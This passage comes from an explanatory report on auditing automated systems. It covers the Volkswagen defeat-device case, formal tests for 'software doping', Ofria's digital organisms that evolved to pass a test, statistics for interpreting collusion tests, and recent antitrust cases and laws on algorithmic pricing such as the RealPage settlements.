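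Differences in driving could not easily explain the gap. The Los Angeles route included part of the 1970s route that engineers had used to create the certification test's speed schedule, yet the Jetta emitted 45 times as much NOx there as in the laboratory. The cars' engines were already warm on the road, while the laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions. The team had scanned the cars for faults and found none. It had also run its portable instruments alongside the laboratory's equipment on the Passat to check that their measurements were comparable.

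The BMW served as a control because it had the same type of emissions equipment as the Passat. It stayed fairly close to the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times as much as allowed. Steep roads might therefore explain some of the Volkswagens' excess emissions, but not their results in ordinary traffic.

Thompson and colleagues found a large discrepancy but could not tell from their measurements what caused it. They suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might inject less exhaust-cleaning fluid so that drivers could refill the tank less often. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested.

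### How regulators confirmed the discrepancy

The study prompted investigations by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB). Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but the agencies kept demanding an explanation. On September 3, 2015, the company admitted that the cars contained "defeat devices", the legal term for features that make emissions controls less effective in normal driving. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reported that roughly 482,000 cars were affected and that they emitted NOx at up to 40 times the standard.

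The agencies also changed their own tests. In a letter to Volkswagen, CARB (2015) said it had added a new screening method to the standard tests and used it on two models with 3.0-liter engines, an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg. The tests produced evidence of defeat devices in these larger engines too. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company then acknowledged that all its 3.0-liter diesels sold in the US since 2009 had a defeat device.

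The EPA had missed the problem for years. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) attributes this to regulators' reliance on a single, precisely defined test. The EPA actually had five standard tests by then, up from one in 1972, but its regulations specified all five in advance. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), the agency relied on these tests and had nothing in place to detect software that behaved differently outside them. The agency also had not thought diesels needed special attention, because they were a tiny share of American cars.

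The EPA has since added random variations on the standard tests, new tests, and measurements on the road. These checks have caught other manufacturers. In January 2017, for example, the agency accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal defeat device in Jeep and Ram diesels. According to the Inspector General's report, a defeat device can also be unintentional, resulting from poor design or from engineers failing to understand how parts of the engine interact.

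### A standard for how much results may change

Computer scientists drew a general test from the case. D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, use "software doping" to mean hidden functions that serve the manufacturer or another favored party against the interests of users or society. They call a program "robustly clean" if inputs close to a standard test always give outputs close to the standard result. For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, the condition is:

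if d_in(i, i′) ≤ κ_in, then d_out(o, o′) ≤ κ_out

Here i is a standard input, i′ is any other input, and o and o′ are the corresponding outputs. The functions d_in and d_out measure the distance between two inputs and between two outputs. The tolerance κ_in is the largest distance allowed between i and i′, and κ_out is the largest distance then allowed between o and o′.

Suppose a car emits 0.04 grams of NOx per kilometer on its official test. The regulator sets κ_in at 10 km/h, so it considers any drive in which the car's speed stays within 10 km/h of the official schedule. It sets κ_out at 0.04 grams per kilometer.

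| Hypothetical drive | Largest difference in speed | NOx per kilometer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test | None | 0.04 g | Reference |
| Slightly faster | 5 km/h | 0.06 g | Passes, since the change is 0.02 g |
| Slightly slower | 5 km/h | 0.30 g | Fails, since the change is 0.26 g |
| Much faster | 25 km/h | 0.30 g | No verdict, since the input is too different |

If κ_in is too small, the standard covers little real driving. If it is too large, it includes conditions in which any car would pollute more. D'Argenio and colleagues also allow the output tolerance to grow with the change in input. If the regulator allowed 0.008 grams for each km/h, a 1 km/h change could add only 0.008 grams instead of the full 0.04.

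The standard deliberately leaves out intent, which is hard to establish. D'Argenio and colleagues give the example of iPhones that stopped working after an update if an unauthorized shop had repaired them. The cause turned out to be a glitch, although it had looked intentional. The standard also checks only consistency, so a pricing program that charges the monopoly price in both the sandbox and the market would pass.

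Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, turned the definition into tests that need no access to the code, and ran them on a real car in a laboratory. They point out that randomness makes a firm verdict harder. If a system can respond to the same input in several ways, the definition requires each response to one input to closely match some response to the other. But an auditor who has not seen a matching response cannot be sure the system would never produce one.

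*Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) describes another vehicle test, which slightly reordered segments of the city-driving part of the official European test and left the faster part unchanged. NOx emissions rose significantly during the unchanged part. The paper calls its results "clear indications of software doping". It also says auditors should discard variations for which physics could explain a drastic rise in emissions. Human drivers can't follow a speed schedule exactly, so the paper allows for small differences in timing as well as in speed. Without that allowance, its analysis would have missed some of the cases it detected.

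### Organisms that evolved to pass a test

A system can come to behave differently under test even when nobody designs it to. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Ofria wanted to study how the organisms cope with frequent mutations while preventing them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

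Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test, and they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They therefore survived the test and copied themselves faster outside it. The system deleted the fast mutants that copied quickly during the test and kept those that did not, so this behaviour could evolve without any organism understanding the test or planning to deceive anyone.

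Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing a test. It would have passed ten independent tests only about once in 1,000 tries, but an organism that performed them 1% of the time would still have passed all ten about 90% of the time. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

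A company could create similar pressure by repeatedly adjusting a pricing program until it passes a known collusion test. The version that passes might have stopped colluding, or it might only behave differently in the test market. The auditor should hold back some tests so that the company can't use them to choose between versions.

### Checks for pricing, ad and control systems

An auditor can test a live system without announcing when or how. In the paired ad experiments, researchers bought ads through ordinary accounts. In a data center, the owner could let the auditor block a vent without telling the controller's supplier when. Carder and colleagues suggest "surprise" driving tests, or tests that regulators change periodically. Such tests cost more than sandbox tests and may inconvenience customers or endanger equipment, so someone must be ready to take over from a controller. The EPA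 (2015) told carmakers to expect extra tests, which it didn't list, and warned that these could take more time and add mileage to the cars. Unannounced tests also miss situations that are too dangerous or expensive to create.

An auditor can run thousands of small variations on a standard test in a sandbox. For example, if one of the two shops described earlier changes its price by 2 when its rival's price changes by only 0.10, the auditor should investigate.

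However, some systems that work correctly change their decisions abruptly. Suppose a route planner counts each minute of lateness as 1 km, so a 100 km route that arrives 10 minutes late has a total cost of 110. If a punctual route lengthens from 109 to 111 km, the planner should switch to the late one. Lateness jumps from 0 to 10 minutes, but the cost of the chosen plan rises only from 109 to 110. The auditor should therefore set the output tolerance on cost, not lateness. Varying the inputs also won't reveal a response to a feature that all sandbox runs share, such as a simulator that never loses a sensor reading.

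Comparing test logs with live logs can show whether a system behaves differently under test. The auditor has to compare similar situations, because overall averages can mislead. Suppose a program always charges 4 in quiet hours and 6 in busy ones. If half the hours in the test are busy, the average price is 5. If 80% of real hours are busy, the average is 5.60, even though the program behaves the same way in both.

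A stricter check is to feed the recorded live inputs into the test copy. If the policy is frozen and deterministic, the copy should reproduce every live decision. A mismatch may mean that the company supplied a different version or that the live system uses an input missing from the logs. This check takes storage and engineers' time, and it has the same limits as any audit that relies on a company's logs.

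Auditors should also repeat the tests after each update to the program, its training data or its reward. If the company updates a program weekly and the auditor tests it every 13 weeks, 12 of every 13 versions go untested. Automating the tests makes each repetition less work, but somebody still has to maintain them and examine the failures. A program that learns continuously has no separate versions to test, so the auditor needs to monitor its live behavior instead, as Ofria did with the organisms.

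Monitoring is also useful for a program that never changes, because a rival's update can change the prices the two programs reach together. A company that runs tests only when it updates its own program would miss this. Monitoring could detect the change, but only after some customers had paid the higher prices.

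## Deciding what a result proves

When a fault is rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate test may be false. To interpret a result, an auditor needs to know how common the fault is as well as how often the test is wrong.

### How much a positive result means

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 markets, and sellers collude in 50 of them. The test catches 80% of the colluding markets and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags 40 colluding markets and about 48 competitive ones, so a flagged market has only a 46% chance of being a colluding one. The general rule is:

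odds after a flag = odds before × (share of colluding markets flagged / share of competitive markets flagged)

If sellers collude in 50 of 1,000 markets, the odds of collusion in any one market are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The test flags 80% of markets with collusion and 5% of those without, so a flag multiplies the odds by 80%/5%, or 16. The odds become 16 to 19, which means a flag is right about 46% of the time. If the regulator tests only markets that have drawn serious complaints, and sellers collude in half of those, a flag is right 94% of the time.

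Passing the test lowers the chance of collusion from 5% to about 1.1%, because 10 of the roughly 912 markets that pass are colluding. A pass is reassuring mainly because collusion was unlikely to begin with. Among markets with serious complaints, 17% of those that pass would still be colluding.

The table shows what happens when the regulator runs more tests on the original 1,000 markets. The percentages use unrounded counts.

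| Markets flagged by | Colluding | Competitive | Chance that a flagged market colludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| Both of two independent tests | 32 | 2 | 93% |
| Both of two tests that share errors | 32 | 24 | 57% |
| At least one of ten independent tests | 50 | 381 | 12% |

A second test with the same accuracy helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's, though requiring both tests to flag a market means missing 18 of the 50 colluding markets. In the third row, the second test also flags half the competitive markets that the first wrongly flagged. This could happen if both tests rely on the same mistaken estimate of the sellers' costs, as a regret audit and a deviation test might.

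The last row shows why an auditor who runs ten tests should not report only the one that raised an alarm. A reader who hears about only that test would put the chance of collusion at 46%, when it is really 12%. Knowing that the market passed the other nine would lower the chance further. A colluding market would fail about eight of the ten tests, so one failure and nine passes would be strong evidence of competition.

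These error rates are invented, and auditors rarely have real ones. They can estimate the rates in a sandbox by testing known punishers and placebos, but a test may produce errors in a real market that it does not produce in the sandbox.

### Ruling out other explanations

A correct result can still have an innocent cause. Suppose a route planner stops scheduling deliveries to villages outside a city. The auditor suspects a misaligned objective, such as a penalty for skipped parcels that is lower than the company intended. The other explanations in the table each predict something different.

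| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| A bug makes the planner drop addresses without a house number | It also skips such addresses in the city, and raising the penalty changes nothing |
| The planner learned badly because it trained on few village routes | Skipping the villages raises the planner's own total cost, and training on more village routes reduces the problem |
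| City orders doubled and filled the vans | The same planner still serves the villages when the auditor gives it last year's orders |
| The company hired a local courier for the villages, a lawful business choice | The courier's records show that the parcels arrived |
| The owner wants profit and accepts losing village customers | The written objective puts profit first, and the owner declines to raise the penalty |

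In the last case, the planner is doing what its owner wants. Villagers may have good reason to object, but their complaint is with the company's objective, so making the software follow that objective more closely would not help them.

Pricing programs can be harder to interpret because simple rules can look like strategy. *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"*, by Nazzini and Henderson, describes a tool on Amazon that cuts a seller's price when its sales drop. If demand falls, several sellers using this rule may cut their prices together, which looks like a price war. The order of events can show whether falling demand or undercutting caused the cuts. If demand fell, every seller lost sales before anyone cut a price, whereas if one seller undercut the others, its sales rose as theirs fell.

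The pricing tool RepricerExpress has a "sleep mode" that can reset prices to a preset maximum overnight to escape a price war. An auditor with only price records might think the program had learned to invite its rivals to raise their prices. An auditor who could also see the settings would find that a person had turned the feature on. That would rule out emergent strategic behavior, though not necessarily a legal problem.

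### How much proof is enough

An engineer deciding whether to launch a system can act on weak evidence if a fault would be expensive. Suppose the error rates above apply to cooling controllers, 5% of which would overheat the servers. Overheating would cost $1 million, and delaying the launch for a full investigation would cost $10,000. Even after a controller passes the test, its 1.1% chance of a fault is an expected loss of about $11,000, so the investigation is still worthwhile.

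A regulator choosing whom to investigate can also tolerate false alarms, because an investigation can provide better evidence. Opening 88 inquiries to find 40 colluding markets is far more efficient than opening 1,000 to find 50. But the firms in the other 48 markets bear legal costs and suspicion they don't deserve, so the regulator should not announce a flag as a finding of collusion.

Courts need stronger evidence. In an American civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that a violation is more likely than not, so a 46% chance would fall short. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. At the start of a civil suit, however, the plaintiff need only allege facts that make a violation plausible.

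Even a 93% chance of collusion might not be enough to win the case. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, requires an agreement, but the tests measure collusion in the economist's sense, which can occur without one.

### When nobody agreed to anything

Harrington (2018) argued that collusion by programs that choose pricing rules without human intervention does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Two shops could buy Q-learning software independently, and the programs could learn to punish price cuts without either owner knowing. An auditor who tested the programs in a sandbox might prove all of this and still have no evidence of the agreement that Section 1 requires.

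Section 5 of the FTC Act may reach further. Mazumdar (2022) argues in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the FTC can use it against collusive conduct without showing an agreement, but acknowledges that appeals courts have narrowed that power by treating tacit collusion, in which firms coordinate without communicating, as lawful.

Market data can sometimes point to communication. In 2013 the regulator of Alberta's electricity market raised concerns that firms were "tagging" anonymous bids to reveal who had made them. Nazzini and Henderson report that a machine-learning program could identify the bidder with 86% accuracy on average. After the regulator's report, the firms seemed to randomize the decimals in their prices, but within three months the program's accuracy was back to 82%. This suggests communication, but a program might also recognize a firm by harmless habits, so the auditor would need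 to show that rivals read the tags and responded to them.

Evidence of an agreement is easier to find when competitors use the same supplier. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) describes a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels that a federal appeals court revived in July 2026. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave current, nonpublic prices and occupancy figures to a shared platform, knew their competitors were doing the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. The court decided only that these allegations were enough for the case to continue. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, said in September that a criminal case would require much stronger proof.

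Las Vegas hotels defeated a similar suit over the pricing tool Rainmaker. In *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, Gardner and Londoño (2026) say that the tool relied on public data in that case. This contrast makes it important for an auditor to record where the data came from, along with how often each firm accepts the software's price.

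### The RealPage settlements

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose rental software featured in the field studies of rents. They alleged that the software used landlords' private data to set competitors' rents, and that some features limited price cuts. In a later filing about one landlord, the department argued that using the software was likely to align landlords' pricing and that the landlords understood this. With this argument, the department tries to show a shared understanding that programs learning separately would lack.

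A federal judge approved RealPage's settlement with the department in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The Justice Department lists its main terms:

- The software may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it calculates a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on nonpublic data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases.
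- The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.
- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

The settlement does not establish that RealPage broke the law. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that the parties agreed to it without a trial and that it is neither evidence against RealPage nor an admission.

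In comments on the proposed terms, the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favors stronger enforcement, warned that limits on data may not be enough because landlords can still enter information they have gathered about competitors. More fundamentally, shared pricing rules can raise rents without any shared data. If RealPage recommended a 20% increase to every landlord in a city, each could safely charge 10% more, knowing that the others had probably received the same advice. The institute asked the department to keep monitoring rents and reopen the case if they stayed above the competitive level.

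Even if all the data is public, an auditor could detect such rules by checking whether the software uses a single landlord's demand estimate or the whole group's.

Landlords have settled too. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, filed in July, would forbid the company to agree "expressly or tacitly" with other landlords to use a particular pricing product. Harrington's proposed adoption test looks for evidence of such an agreement. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that LivCor, another landlord, settled with nine states for $7 million. In October 2026, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026).

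Several states are still suing RealPage. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that a Tennessee federal judge let the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. They cannot seek damages for residents, because the renters' own settlements cover those claims. In a North Carolina case, other states have asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that its federal settlement makes their antitrust claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

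### New state laws and European guidelines

Some states restrict shared pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, bans using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also bans coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. Under the law, a plaintiff's complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. A New York law in force since December 2025 bans landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends prices.

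Both laws concern software that several businesses share. They would probably not cover two sellers whose separate programs learned to collude by reacting to each other's public prices.

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty may cover such cases, because it bans abuse of a dominant position, which several companies can hold together. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted on September 3, this "collective dominance" can rest on tacit coordination, without an agreement. The Commission has rarely used Article 102 this way, but expects that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

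To show tacit coordination, the Commission looks at whether companies can reach a common understanding, monitor each other and deter cheating, and whether outsiders or customers could disrupt the arrangement. It does not have to prove that anyone has threatened or punished a rival, as long as a credible deterrent exists. A deviation test could provide evidence of that deterrent. The companies might respond that a longer series of price cuts would have been profitable, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found for simulated sellers.

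Collective dominance is illegal only if the companies abuse it, though the Commission generally does not have to prove that they intended to. The new guidelines cover only exclusionary abuses, which drive out or hold back competitors. High prices would have to count as a different kind of abuse, which exploits customers directly, and the guidelines say only that their approach to dominance is relevant there too. *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Article 102 of the Treaty* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticized an earlier draft for a "category mistake", because tacit coordination harms customers through collusion, not by excluding rivals. ITIF added that exclusionary conduct can make coordination less likely.

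### Whether the law should cover more

David Fisher, a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, wants US courts to treat more tacit coordination as an illegal agreement. *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* (Fisher, 2026) argues that courts demand so much evidence partly because they assume cartels are unstable. If algorithms make cartels more durable, a court that infers collusion from suspicious prices is less likely to be wrong, and letting a real cartel continue does more damage.

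Fisher also argues that a judge can remedy algorithmic pricing by banning a shared pricing algorithm. This answers an old objection: courts have been reluctant to call parallel high prices illegal because a judge can't sensibly set every price in a market or order shops to ignore their competitors. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, similarly argues that courts can tell firms to avoid anticompetitive algorithms without controlling prices or suppressing public price information.

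This works best when competitors share one product, because the judge knows what to ban. When each seller uses its own program, the judge would need a way to decide which programs are anticompetitive, such as a deviation test or Hartline and colleagues' regret audit, and would have to accept its errors. Fisher (2025) also acknowledges possible benefits of pricing algorithms. In some models discussed there, better forecasts could break up a cartel by tempting members to undercut it when they expect high demand.

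Gardner and Londoño think existing law is enough. In their view, the RealPage case shows that enforcers can already stop competitors from pooling private data, while the Las Vegas case shows that using the same tool isn't necessarily collusion. They argue that programs collude in experiments only under special conditions, such as few sellers and no new competitors. Pricing software can also help small firms compete with large ones that have their own analysts. They would rather make it easier for competitors to enter the market, for example by relaxing zoning laws so that developers can build more housing.

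Gardner and Londoño's argument is strongest against a ban on pricing software in general. It is weaker on collusion that programs learn independently, because the RealPage case involved a common supplier and private data, and ended without a ruling on whether anyone broke the law. Gardner and Londoño note that settlements bind only the parties and set no precedent. Experiments have produced evidence of higher prices, and so have studies of German fuel stations and American apartments, although neither of those two studies shows that programs learned to collude.

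The two sides disagree partly about how common algorithmic collusion is, and nobody has a reliable estimate. The rate affects how much a flag from the test described earlier proves. If sellers collude in 1% of markets, a flag is right about 14% of the time, and wider liability would mostly catch innocent firms. If they collude in 20%, a flag is right 80% of the time.
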